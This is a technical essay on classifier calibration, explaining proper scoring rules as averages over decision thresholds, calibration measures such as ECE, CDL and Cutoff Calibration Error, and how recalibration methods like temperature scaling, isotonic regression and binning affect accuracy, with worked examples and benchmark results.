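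People also use the AUC when there is no limit on capacity. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, the AUC corresponds to an average cost over thresholds drawn from the model's own predictions. Model B's AUC therefore reflects its costs at thresholds of 0.575 and 0.02, while the AUC of a recalibrated Model A reflects costs at 0.95, 0.20 and 0.02. This is a strange way to weigh costs, because the harm of missing a cancer doesn't depend on which probabilities a model produces.

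### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score treats every model the same way, because it averages the cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. To see why, scale the costs so that a false alarm costs *t* and a miss costs 1 − *t*, which makes *t* the decision threshold. Suppose a model states a probability *p* for a case that turns out positive. Users whose threshold is above *p* miss it and pay 1 − *t*, and the others pay nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, the cost is

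$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12(1-p)^2$$

If the case turns out negative, users whose threshold is below *p* raise a false alarm and pay *t*:

$$\int_0^p t\,dt=\tfrac12p^2$$

Both results are half the squared error, so the average cost is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues trace this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. With costs that add up to 10, the average total cost over all thresholds is 298 for Model A and 548 for Model B.

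Log loss is also an average of this kind, but it weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. Model A's miscalibration mostly hurts users with low thresholds, which is why it makes up more than a quarter of the model's log loss but only about a tenth of its Brier score.

In 2017, Assel and colleagues criticized the Brier score for including thresholds that no doctor would consider. Nobody demands a 90% chance of cancer before ordering a biopsy. Flores and colleagues agree that this is a problem but think the solution is a narrower average. If the plausible thresholds lie between *a* and *b*, we can *clip* each prediction, replacing anything below *a* with *a* and anything above *b* with *b*. The average cost per case over that range is then

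$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\Bigl[\text{average of }(y-\text{clip}(p))^2-\text{average of }(y-\text{clip}(y))^2\Bigr]$$

where *y* is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. The second average is the part of the clipped score that even a perfect model would have.

For thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15, this formula gives the last row of the table, in which Model B costs 200 less than Model A. Model A has the better full Brier score because it does much better at thresholds that these users would never choose. The clipped score is no longer strictly proper, however. A case gets the same score whether the model gives it a probability of 0.15 or 0.99, so a model can score well even if its probabilities outside the range are nonsensical.

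The breast cancer example in the same paper has a similar reversal. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose estimated risk is above a threshold, but they disagree about whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with two models built with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and set up one of the XGBoost models with an internal threshold of 2%. That model had the worst Brier score of the four, at 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others, but its clipped score between 1.66% and 3% was 18% lower than theirs.

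The ordinary XGBoost model had the lowest AUC of the four (0.574) but also the lowest log loss (0.155, compared with 0.156 for the logistic regressions), because its better calibration made up for ranking patients slightly worse. None of the four models ranks patients well, so the example is more useful as a warning about choosing a measure than as advice on predicting breast cancer.

Researchers rarely use proper scores for evaluation. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences for how researchers evaluated two-class models. More than half of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, reported accuracy. At CHIL, a health conference, the AUC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper score. These figures cover research evaluations,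 so they don't show how often somebody has deployed the wrong model. But they do suggest that a developer who picks a model from published results will usually be relying on accuracy or AUC.

### What calibration guarantees to every user

An average over thresholds can hide a bad result for one user. For a user whose threshold is 0.05, Model A costs 499, while acting on everybody would cost only 379. That user would be better off ignoring the model, even though its Brier score is less than a third of the base-rate predictor's. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, prove more generally that optimizing forecasts for one proper score, such as the Brier score, can't guarantee that every user does about as well as with the base rate.

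Calibration provides this kind of guarantee even if the modeller doesn't know anyone's costs. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, divide the guarantee into two parts, "no surprises" and "no regrets".

"No surprises" means that users' actual cost matches the cost the predictions led them to expect. At a threshold of 0.1, where a miss costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, a user who trusts Model A's predictions expects 2 false alarms and 6.6 misses, for a total cost of about 61. The actual cost is 478. A user of Model B expects 170 false alarms and 12 misses, for a total cost of 278, and the actual result is the same.

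"No regrets" refers to *swap regret*. Suppose a user acts on a model's predictions for a year, then looks back at the outcomes and considers rules such as "whenever the model said 3%, act anyway". The swap regret is the average payoff that the best set of such rules would have added.

To see why calibrated predictions leave no user with swap regret, take all the cases for which the model states *p*. Let *U*(*a*, 1) be the payoff from an action *a* if the case is positive and *U*(*a*, 0) the payoff if it is negative. A user who trusts the model chooses the action with the highest value of

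$$p\,U(a,1)+(1-p)\,U(a,0)$$

If the model is calibrated, a share *p* of the cases to which it assigns probability *p* are positive. Each action's expected payoff then equals the average payoff that action would have produced in those cases, so the user who chose the action with the highest expected payoff chose the best one. The same is true for every other stated probability, any payoffs and any number of actions. The guarantee is the same for a doctor choosing between discharge, a scan and surgery as for a bank that only blocks or approves payments. Conversely, if a model is miscalibrated, some possible user has swap regret.

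Swap regret is easy to confuse with weaker measures. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, define a weaker version in terms of actions, so its rules have the form "whenever I left a case alone, act instead". *External regret* is weaker still, because it compares the user's choices only with taking one fixed action every time.

A user of Model A at a threshold of 0.1 would have saved 200 by acting whenever the model predicted 3%. But only 6.5% of the 800 cases the user left alone were positive, so acting on all of them would have made things worse. The user therefore has swap regret over predictions, but no swap regret over actions and no external regret. From here on, "swap regret" means the version over predictions.

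### The worst case over all users

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn the guarantee into a measure called the *Calibration Decision Loss* (CDL). It is the largest swap regret that any user could have, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs need a limit because scaling them up would otherwise make the loss arbitrarily large. The CDL is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model.

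Model A's worst threshold is just above 0.03, where the second group goes untreated although its true rate is 0.20. The loss there was 340 for the 1,000 cases with costs that add up to 10, or 0.035 per case when the costs are rescaled so that the larger one is 1. Hu and Wu prove that allowing more complicated decisions can at most double the worst loss from a single threshold, so Model A's CDL is between 0.035 and 0.07.

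They also relate it to the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}^2\le\text{CDL}\le2\,\text{ECE}$$

A small ECE therefore protects every user, provided the true ECE is small and not only the estimate. But a large ECE can be harmless, because a wrong probability doesn't hurt a user if it stays on the correct side of their threshold.

Even the worst-off user's loss can be much smaller than the ECE. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 evenly spaced probabilities equally often, and each is wrong by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1. A user with a threshold of 0.5 can make wrong decisions only on forecasts within 0.1 of it, which are about a fifth of all forecasts. The true frequencies of those forecasts are on average only 0.05 past the threshold. If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, the average loss is at most about 0.02.

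Kleinberg and colleagues' own measure, *U-calibration*, gives a weaker guarantee than CDL. It is the largest external regret over all users, where external regret compares a user's results with what they would have got from the base rate. If it is zero, no user would have done better by ignoring the individual forecasts. Model A's U-calibration is above zero because users like the one with a threshold of 0.05 would have done better with the base rate.

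A forecaster can have zero U-calibration error without being calibrated. Hu and Wu describe one who says 25% on days when it never rains and 75% on days when it always does. Both kinds of day are equally common. These forecasts are at least as useful to everyone as a constant 50%, so their U-calibration error is zero. But somebody who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 80% or more never takes one and gets wet on half of all days. Recalibration would fix this completely. U-calibration error never exceeds CDL, so it is at most twice the ECE.

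A developer can use U-calibration to test whether a model is safe to release, and CDL to measure how much a user could lose by trusting its probabilities as they are.

The difference between ECE and CDL also matters for people who forecast one event after another and can't assume that the future will resemble the past, because they can protect users more easily than they can achieve a low ECE. No method can guarantee that the ECE of *T* such forecasts shrinks as fast as 1/√*T*. Roth and Shi showed that forecasters can reduce every user's swap regret over actions at about that rate, but their bound gets worse as users have more actions available. Hu and Wu removed this dependence and extended the result to CDL.

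### Can anyone check the guarantee with data?

The ECE of Models A and B is easy to calculate because they use only two or three different probabilities, each for hundreds of cases. Most models give almost every case its own probability, which leaves no group of identical predictions in which to compare the observed frequency with the stated probability. People therefore sort similar predictions into bins.

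Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend entirely on the choice of bins. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) describes a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always rains. With ten equal bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two forecasts, and the ECE is 0.5001. With five equal bins, both forecasts fall in the bin from 40% to 60%. The average forecast and the observed frequency in that bin are both 50%, so the ECE is 0, even though someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is 50% or more makes the wrong choice every day.

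The second problem is that the ECE counts chance variation as error. When a bin holds only a few cases, the observed frequency will almost never match the true one exactly, and gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads 1,000 predictions evenly between 0 and 1, its ECE should be 0, but it will average about 0.03 with ten equal bins and about 0.10 with a hundred. More data reduces this bias if the number of bins stays the same, but wide bins hide errors like those of the 50.01% forecaster.

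No estimator can avoid this problem in general. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a theorem about the squared version of ECE, which averages the squared gaps. If a model's predictions cover some range around 0.5, then for any estimator there is a population where the average estimate is wrong by almost 0.125 or more, however large the sample. This is because the true frequencies could vary between neighbouring predictions too finely for any sample to reveal.

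Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, named two properties we want in a calibration measure. A measure is *testable* if we can estimate it reliably from data, and *actionable* if a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable. The *distance to calibration*, which is how far the predictions are from those of the nearest calibrated model, can be estimated well but doesn't guarantee good decisions. For the 50.01% forecaster it is only about 0.0001, because always saying 50% would be calibrated, yet a user who relied on that figure would still make every decision wrongly.

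Their solution, the *Cutoff Calibration Error*, looks at ranges of predictions instead of single values. For any range, add up the differences between outcomes and predictions, and divide by the total number of cases. The measure is the largest result, ignoring its sign, over all possible ranges. For Model A the worst range covers the second and third groups:

$$0.2\times0.17+0.6\times0.019=0.045$$

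There are no bins to choose, and the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* cases. Rossellini and colleagues prove a margin of error of about 0.22 for 10,000 cases at 95% confidence, which is too wide to be much use. Actual estimates seem to vary much less. In simulations from *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the estimates had a standard deviation of at most 0.016 with 1,000 cases.

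Cutoff Calibration Error is testable because it gives users a weaker guarantee. When costs add up to 1, trusting the stated probabilities adds at most twice this error to a user's loss, compared with using the best *monotone* reinterpretation, in which a higher stated probability never gets a lower revised one. Rossellini and colleagues think this is the right comparison because nobody would take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

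Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone reinterpretations miss errors such as overconfidence. This doesn't seem right, because moving every probability closer to 0.5 is a monotone correction. Their objection does apply to models that rank some cases in the wrong order, as in the earlier example, where outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 corresponded to true rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7.

Gopalan and colleagues worked out which sets of reinterpretations make the loss testable. These include monotone reinterpretations and those that cross any given threshold only a limited number of times. Allowing all smooth reinterpretations makes the loss impossible to estimate, even if a small change in the prediction can cause only a small change in the revised value. A smooth curve can still move slightly above and below a threshold any number of times, and each crossing changes a decision.

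The same paper shows that, given enough data, isotonic regression does essentially as well as any monotone correction for every bounded proper score at once. A developer who doesn't know users' costs can therefore fit one curve for everyone, instead of a different correction for each set of costs.

Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both protect users against every reinterpretation and be testable if users act on the exact probabilities. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model never makes the same prediction twice. Looking back at any sample, a user could write a separate rule for each case, such as "act when the model says 41.327%", and avoid every mistake. The regret measured on the sample would then be large, however big the sample, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

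They solve this by asking users to round predictions to a grid before acting, so that many cases share each value and the outcomes are informative again. The new measure, *Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss* (SCDL), is approximately the CDL of the rounded predictions. SCDL automatically sets the grid spacing to roughly match the measured loss. A user who rounds to that grid has a swap regret of at most four times SCDL, and the estimation error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*n*.

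The same argument partly restores the case for the binned ECE. If users round their predictions to the bins, twice the binned ECE is an upper bound on their swap regret. The best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, which would be about ten for 1,000 cases. But the estimate improves more slowly with additional data than SCDL does.

Bairaktari and colleagues tested these measures on simulated data with a logistic regression model. With 1,000 cases, SCDL had the smallest standard deviation in three of four settings, partly because its values tend to be smaller. When they reversed the model's predictions, so that higher probabilities meant lower risk, the Cutoff Calibration Error no longer tracked the users' actual swap regret, SCDL tracked it moderately well, and the binned ECE still tracked it closely. This is an extreme test, since most real classifiers would never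 be completely reversed. For an ordinary model that ranks cases roughly correctly, the Cutoff Calibration Error is simpler and requires nothing from the users.

Chatterjee and Barber's *rankECE* also avoids bins. It sorts the cases by stated probability, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus prediction) by the next case's error, and averages the products. Neighbouring cases have almost the same prediction, so a systematic error pushes both in the same direction and makes the product positive on average. Random errors are independent and cancel out, which removes the bias that ordinary ECE has in small samples.

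RankECE estimates the average squared gap, which is also the calibration part of the Brier score. Hu and Wu show that CDL is at most twice the square root of that gap. But rankECE can be too low if the true frequencies change sharply between neighbouring predictions, so it supports this limit only when those frequencies change fairly smoothly.

### No regret doesn't mean good predictions

A user with no swap regret can't gain by reinterpreting a model's predictions, but could still do much better with a different model. The base-rate predictor, Model B and a recalibrated Model A are all perfectly calibrated, so each has zero ECE, CDL and U-calibration error. Yet at a threshold of 0.3, their costs are 1,694, 594 and 394, respectively.

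Any calibration measure, including the new ones, has this weakness. Rossellini and colleagues point out that a developer can always pass a calibration test by predicting the average outcome for every case.

Choosing among calibrated models by ECE is worse than choosing at random, because the small-sample bias favours uninformative models. The calibrated model with 1,000 evenly spread predictions had an expected ECE of about 0.03 with ten bins. If half of the cases are positive, a model that predicts 0.5 for every case puts all 1,000 in one bin, and its expected ECE is only about 0.013. The uninformative model will therefore usually appear better calibrated, even though both models are perfectly calibrated.

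## Does recalibrating a trained model change its accuracy?

Recalibrating Model A from the 1,000-case example corrects its probabilities without changing any label. With other models, recalibration can change a label by moving a probability across 0.5 or by swapping the top two of several classes, and the new label may be wrong where the old one was right. If this happened often and lowered accuracy much, "recalibrate the more accurate model" would be poor advice.

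### With unlimited data, accuracy can't fall

Take all the cases to which a model gives the same probabilities, say 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for three classes. They all get the first class as their label. If shares $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ of them really belong to the three classes, that label is right for a share $q_1$. A perfect recalibration replaces the stated probabilities with these shares, so the label becomes the class with the largest share. The accuracy within the group changes by

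$$\max(q_1,q_2,q_3)-q_1\ge0$$

The same is true of every other group, so the model's overall accuracy can't fall. It rises if, in any group, the class the model rates most probable isn't the most common one. One variant of Model A assigned a probability of 0.55 to its second group, whose true rate is 0.20, so it labeled 160 negative cases positive. Perfect recalibration would change that group's labels to negative and raise accuracy from 81.8% to 93.8%.

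In practice we have to estimate the share of positives in each group from held-out cases, and an estimate can fall on the wrong side of 50%. Suppose 52% of a group is positive and the held-out data include 25 of its cases. The chance that fewer than half of the 25 are positive is 42%. If that happens, the recalibrated model labels the whole group negative, and its accuracy there drops from 52% to 48%. If 80% of the group were positive, a wrong flip would lower accuracy by 60 points, but the chance of one would be less than 1 in 2,000. Sampling errors therefore mostly flip labels in groups where the share is near 50%, and those flips change accuracy little.

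There is little reason to worry about recalibration reducing accuracy when a model has two classes and a decent amount of data. Accuracy falls more with methods that give many cases or classes the same probability, and with methods that correct each class separately.

### What each method does to the labels

A neural network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*. It turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For other classifiers, the logarithm of each predicted probability can serve as the score.

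*Temperature scaling* divides all of a model's scores by one positive number, the temperature, chosen to minimize log loss on the held-out data. With a temperature of 2, the probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 become 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23. The model is less confident, but dividing by a positive number can't change which score is the largest, so the label stays the same even when it is wrong. For example, no temperature would move the 0.55 in the Model A variant below 0.5.

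*Platt scaling*, for two classes, multiplies the log-odds of the stated probability *p* by a number and adds a constant:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\alpha\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\beta$$

The constant β moves the point where the corrected probability crosses 0.5. If α is 1 and β is −0.5, that point moves from 0.5 to 0.62, and every case with an original probability between the two changes from positive to negative. The ranking of the cases stays the same as long as α is positive, so the AUC doesn't change even though the accuracy can. *Beta calibration* adds a third parameter by giving log *p* and log(1 − *p*) separate weights, which lets the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. This method can also move the crossing point.

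These formulas assume a shape for the correction. If the shape is wrong, the crossing point can end up in the wrong place however much data there is. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that the corrected probability never falls as the stated one rises. Suppose five held-out cases, in order of stated probability, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is positive and 0 is negative. The outcomes fall once, between the second case and the third, so the method averages those two, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

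The method shows two typical faults in this small example. It ties the second and third cases, although the model had ranked one above the other, and it gives probabilities of 0 and 1 based on only one or two cases. *Centred isotonic regression* joins the steps with sloping lines, which removes most of the ties. *Venn–Abers calibration* fits the isotonic curve twice for each new case, once as if the case were negative and once as if it were positive, and combines the two results into one probability.

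*Histogram binning* sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the share of positives in its bin. With ten bins of equal width, 0.5 is a boundary, so a label can change only if the share of positives in its bin falls on the other side of 0.5 from the bin itself. With bins that hold equal numbers of cases, one bin might run from 0.35 to 0.70. All its cases then get the same label, regardless of their original probabilities.

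Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling together with two extensions for more than two classes. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own multiplier and constant. In the example above, a constant of 0.2 for the second class would be enough to rank it, at 0.40, above the first class, at 0.45. *Matrix scaling* makes each new score a weighted sum of all the old scores plus a constant, so it has *K*(*K* + 1) parameters for *K* classes, which is 12 for three classes and 1,001,000 for a thousand. *Dirichlet calibration* and *structured matrix scaling* use the same formula but penalize large parameters to avoid fitting noise in a small sample.

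### Correcting one class at a time

*One-versus-rest* calibration applies two-class methods to many-class problems by treating each class in turn as "positive" and all the others as "negative". It corrects each class's probability separately, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a case probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and correcting each class separately changes them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.15. These add up to 0.95, so dividing each by 0.95 gives final probabilities of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. The predicted label has switched from the first class to the second. The division can't switch it back, because it scales all three numbers by the same factor.

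The switch can be a mistake even if every correction is exactly right. Suppose a model gives 100 cases probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 for three classes, and 44, 41 and 15 of the cases belong to those classes. Another 100 cases also have 0.45 for the first class but different probabilities for the other two, and 32 of them belong to the first class. Of the 200 cases with 0.45 for the first class, 76, or 38%, therefore belong to it. A third group of 100 cases has 0.40 for the second class, as the first group does, and 43 of them belong to it. Of the 200 cases with 0.40 for the second class, 84, or 42%, therefore belong to it.

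| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| True share among these 100 cases | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Correct frequency for each number on its own | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The original label was right for 44 of the first 100 cases, and the new label is right for 41. More data wouldn't prevent this drop. The argument that accuracy can't fall assumes that recalibration uses the true class shares among cases with the same full set of predicted probabilities, but one-versus-rest calibration treats each class's probability separately.

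With many classes, there is also too little data for each correction. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where a held-out set of 25,000 images contains only about 25 positives for each class. The paper reports that one-versus-rest calibration often lowers accuracy in practice. It proposes keeping the model's label and using a two-class method to estimate the probability that the label is correct. This method can learn from all 25,000 images, and it can't change the label because it only adjusts the confidence. However, it doesn't correct the probabilities of the other classes. That is fine for deciding which predictions a person should review, but a doctor weighing three possible diagnoses needs all three probabilities.

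### Corrections that keep the classes in order

Temperature scaling belongs to a larger family of corrections that can't change the predicted label. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, define a correction as order-preserving if it keeps every tie and every inequality between a case's class scores. This condition is slightly stronger than needed to preserve accuracy, which depends only on the top class. It also keeps the second and third choices in place, which matters for a service that shows its five best guesses.

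A theorem by Rahimi and colleagues describes every continuous correction that keeps a model's scores in the same order. Such a correction sorts the scores, replaces each gap between neighbours with any positive gap (ties stay ties), sets the lowest score to any value, and returns the scores to their original places. For example, scores of 3, 2 and 0 have gaps of 1 and 2. Replacing the gaps with 0.4 and 1.5 and leaving the lowest score at 0 gives scores of 1.9, 1.5 and 0, which lowers the top probability from 0.71 to 0.55. Temperature scaling can only multiply both gaps by the same factor. Rahimi and colleagues built a neural network that learns the new gaps from held-out data, and a simpler version that applies one increasing function to every score.

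With two classes, an order-preserving correction leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. Platt scaling with a nonzero constant doesn't, so it can change which class ranks higher within a case, and therefore the label. It still keeps the cases in order of risk, which is the order the AUC depends on.

Recent methods are meant to make the corrections more flexible without giving up the guarantee. MCCT, from 2025, sorts the scores and gives each rank its own multiplier and constant, with limits that keep the scores in the same order. *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (Zhao, Zhan and Shen, 2026) introduces InvLT, which applies one small neural network to every score. A second network is trained to recover the original score from the new one. If it always succeeded, the first network's output could never rise and then fall as the score increased,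 because two different scores would have the same output. Training penalizes failures at a set of sample points, so InvLT encourages the right order but can't guarantee it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the error rate was 4.52% before recalibration, 4.69% after recalibration without the penalty, and 4.52% with it.

That turned out to be weak evidence of success. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026), who had helped develop the method, fitted it ten times on ImageNet. Four of the ten curves decreased over a range containing 32% to 55% of the test scores. Neither the accuracy nor the calibration error showed this. Most of an image's 1,000 scores belong to classes with no chance of being the top prediction, so presumably the curves were mostly reordering those.

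Their new design rules this out by construction. It replaces a score *u* with

$$\alpha\,\bigl(u+h(u;v)\bigr)$$

where α is positive and *h* is a small network that can't rise or fall as fast as *u* does. The sum always increases with *u*, so the order is safe. The extra input *v* summarizes the whole case, for example by its two largest probabilities, so each case can have its own curve. This is useful because the same top score can mean different things. Among images from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, whose top score was between 10 and 11, the uncorrected model was overconfident by 18 points when the runner-up was close and by only 4 when it wasn't.

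On CIFAR-100, the new method reached an ECE of 1.89%, compared with 3.43% for the best of twelve earlier methods. On ImageNet, it only matched InvLT. The InvLT paper reported 1.67% for its own method on CIFAR-100, but according to its appendix, the settings of the tuned methods were chosen by their ECE on the test data, so that figure is probably too low. The guarantee about labels doesn't depend on any of these comparisons.

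### Is there a price for never changing a label?

Ma and Blaschko (2021), in *Meta-Cal*, argue that corrections which never change a label can't calibrate a model perfectly. When a label is wrong, the ideal confidence would be 0. But the confidence is the largest of *k* probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be lower than 1/*k*. If the label has to stay, every wrong prediction leaves a gap of at least 1/*k*, and Ma and Blaschko prove that the worst possible choice of bins gives an estimated ECE above

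$$\frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{k}$$

The limit is small when there are many classes. It is 0.0002 for one of their ImageNet models, which is 77% accurate, and 0.008 for a ten-class model that is 92% accurate.

I think the theorem reflects a problem with estimating ECE from tiny bins rather than a real limit on calibration, even where the formula gives a larger number. Recalibrated Model A keeps all its labels, is 93.8% accurate and has an ECE of 0, although the formula would give 0.031. The proof relies on bins that separate the right predictions from the wrong ones, which is possible when every case has its own probability and its own bin. With such bins, even a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all slightly different but close to 0.8 would have a measured ECE of about 0.32, because each bin contains a single case that is either right or wrong.

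Ma and Blaschko's Meta-Cal, which builds on this idea, deliberately gives up some labels. It finds the cases whose probabilities are most spread out, which are the most likely to be wrong, and replaces the model's output for them with equal probabilities for all classes. It applies temperature scaling to the rest. The user limits the share of originally correct predictions that may be lost. With a limit of 5%, the ECE of the 77% accurate ImageNet model was 0.014, compared with 0.021 for temperature scaling alone. If the method reached this limit, accuracy would fall by nearly 4 percentage points, while the reduction in ECE would be less than one point.

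This is a bad trade-off if somebody has to act on every label. It makes more sense if the flagged cases go to a person, which is one of the uses Ma and Blaschko have in mind. The model would then decline to answer some cases and be more accurate on the others.

A recalibration method that never changes a model's predicted labels can't fix labels that are wrong because of miscalibration. How much this matters depends on how often methods that can change labels improve them in real models.

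### Accuracy before and after recalibration in 1,791 experiments

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) provide the largest body of evidence in *CalArena*. They ran dozens of recalibration methods on the saved predictions of trained models, in 1,791 experiments that each pair one model with one dataset. They fitted every correction on validation data and measured the results on separate test data. The models range from logistic regression and random forests to recent neural networks for tables and images.

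They rank the methods by how much each one improves the Brier score. Since no correction based on a model's output can reduce its refinement error, an improvement has to come from better calibration, minus any refinement lost along the way. But their appendix also lists the average change in accuracy. For two classes, in percentage points:

| Method | Classical models, tables (832) | Recent models, tables (314) | Images (13) |
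|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Platt scaling | +0.04 | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Beta calibration | +0.02 | +0.11 | +0.55 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| Binning, equal widths | −0.13 | +0.02 | −0.20 |
| Binning, equal counts | −0.57 | −0.23 | +0.69 |

Brackets show the number of experiments in each column. The −0.01 for temperature scaling should be impossible. It was most likely caused by a few predictions so close to 0.5 that rounding decided the label.

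On tabular data, almost all of these changes are too small to matter, and the margins of error are larger than the changes. This is a little surprising because Berta and colleagues chose each model's settings by AUC, which doesn't depend on where the 0.5 threshold falls. One might have expected many models to have a misplaced threshold and to gain from a correction.

Recalibration can change an individual model's accuracy even when the average change is close to zero. The margin for Platt scaling on the classical models is ±0.25 points across 104 datasets, which implies that single results typically differed from the average by about 1.3 points. Anyone who recalibrates a single model should therefore compare its accuracy before and after on fresh data.

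With more than two classes, the choice of method matters much more. In this table, the last four methods correct each class separately.

| Method | Classical models, tables (520) | Recent models, tables (84) | Images (20) | ImageNet (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vector scaling | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.62 | −0.11 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.17 | −0.01 | −4.39 | – |
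| Structured matrix scaling | +0.16 | +0.07 | +0.83 | – |
| Platt scaling | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.40 | −0.23 |
| Isotonic regression | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.16 | −1.01 |
| Binning, equal widths | −0.22 | −0.24 | −0.62 | −6.02 |
| Binning, equal counts | −4.31 | −1.29 | −10.92 | −73.73 |

The 73.73-point loss in accuracy follows from how the method works. It used ten bins for each class, so the top bin for "goldfish" holds the tenth of all images that the model rates most likely to be goldfish. Only one image in a thousand is a goldfish, so even if the top bin contains every one of them, the share of goldfish in it is 1%. The same goes for the other 999 classes. An average image is in the top bin of about 100 classes and gets a probability of about 1% for each, so small chance differences in the sample decide which one becomes the label. With ten equally common classes, a top bin would be about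 the size of the class, and the problem would be much milder.

The same method improved the ECE on ImageNet by 2.84 points. This can happen because a model that gives its labels a confidence of about 1%, and is hardly ever right, is fairly well calibrated. On the classical two-class models, equal-count binning ranked first of the 20 entries on ECE but last on both accuracy and the Brier score. Someone who chooses a recalibration method by ECE alone could therefore pick the one that lowers accuracy the most.

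Binning tended to reduce accuracy even with better settings. In Zhan and Shen's tests, it raised the error rate by 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, to 22.2%, and by 2.1 points on ImageNet, to 19.9%. Results like these probably contribute to the belief that calibration reduces accuracy. Binning loses accuracy because it discards information, and smoother methods reduce calibration error without this loss.

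Matrix scaling and structured matrix scaling use the same formula and differ only in the penalty on large parameters. On images, matrix scaling lowered accuracy by 4.39 points, while structured matrix scaling raised it by 0.83 (±0.48), a gain that is probably real. Structured matrix scaling also improved the Brier score on images by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling. Requiring labels to stay the same would therefore have made the probabilities worse and the labels slightly less accurate. On ImageNet, where a full matrix would have about a million parameters, the best method was a variant of temperature scaling that never changes a label. It mixes the corrected probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes.

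The image results come from only a few datasets, and the benchmark doesn't include language models. All the methods ran with fixed settings, so some of the weaker ones might do better after tuning.

### The cost of holding out data

Every method here needs labelled cases that the model didn't train on. CalArena compares each model with a recalibrated copy, so its tables don't show how much the model might have improved by training on those cases. If a developer would have set aside a validation set anyway, reusing it for recalibration takes no data away from training. Otherwise, holding out cases for recalibration leaves fewer for training.

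Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 models on 30 tabular datasets with two classes. The uncalibrated models trained on all the training data, while the recalibrated ones gave up part of it to fit one of five corrections, so the comparison includes any effect of training on less data. The predicted label was always the class with a probability above 0.5.

Accuracy again hardly changed. Isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration and Venn–Abers calibration raised it slightly on average, by at most 0.008%. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that is less than one extra correct label in 10,000. The fifth method, Pearsonify, slightly lowered accuracy.

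The effect on the probabilities was much larger and varied more. On average, Venn–Abers calibration reduced log loss by 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7%, and Platt scaling by 9.8%, though Platt scaling raised it about as often as it lowered it. Isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. These averages depend heavily on models that had a lot to gain. Recalibration generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, and generally hurt CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees. TabICL, a pretrained neural network for tables, had the best log loss of all the models and also ranked ahead of its recalibrated versions.

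Such a result could come from a bad correction or from training the model on less data, and Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that their design can't separate the two. Platt scaling and beta calibration don't change how the cases are ranked, so neither should affect the AUC. Yet with every method, including these two, the AUC fell more often than it rose. At least for these two methods, the most likely reason is the smaller training set. The average falls were small, below 1%, but a model that is already well calibrated gains nothing from recalibration to offset them.

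Calibration measures also don't reliably show which models would benefit from recalibration. The base-rate predictor was one of the 21 models, and it had the best average rank on the ECI, a relative of the ECE, ahead of TabICL and CatBoost. A better test is to compare the log loss or Brier score with and without recalibration, on data not used to train the model or fit the correction.

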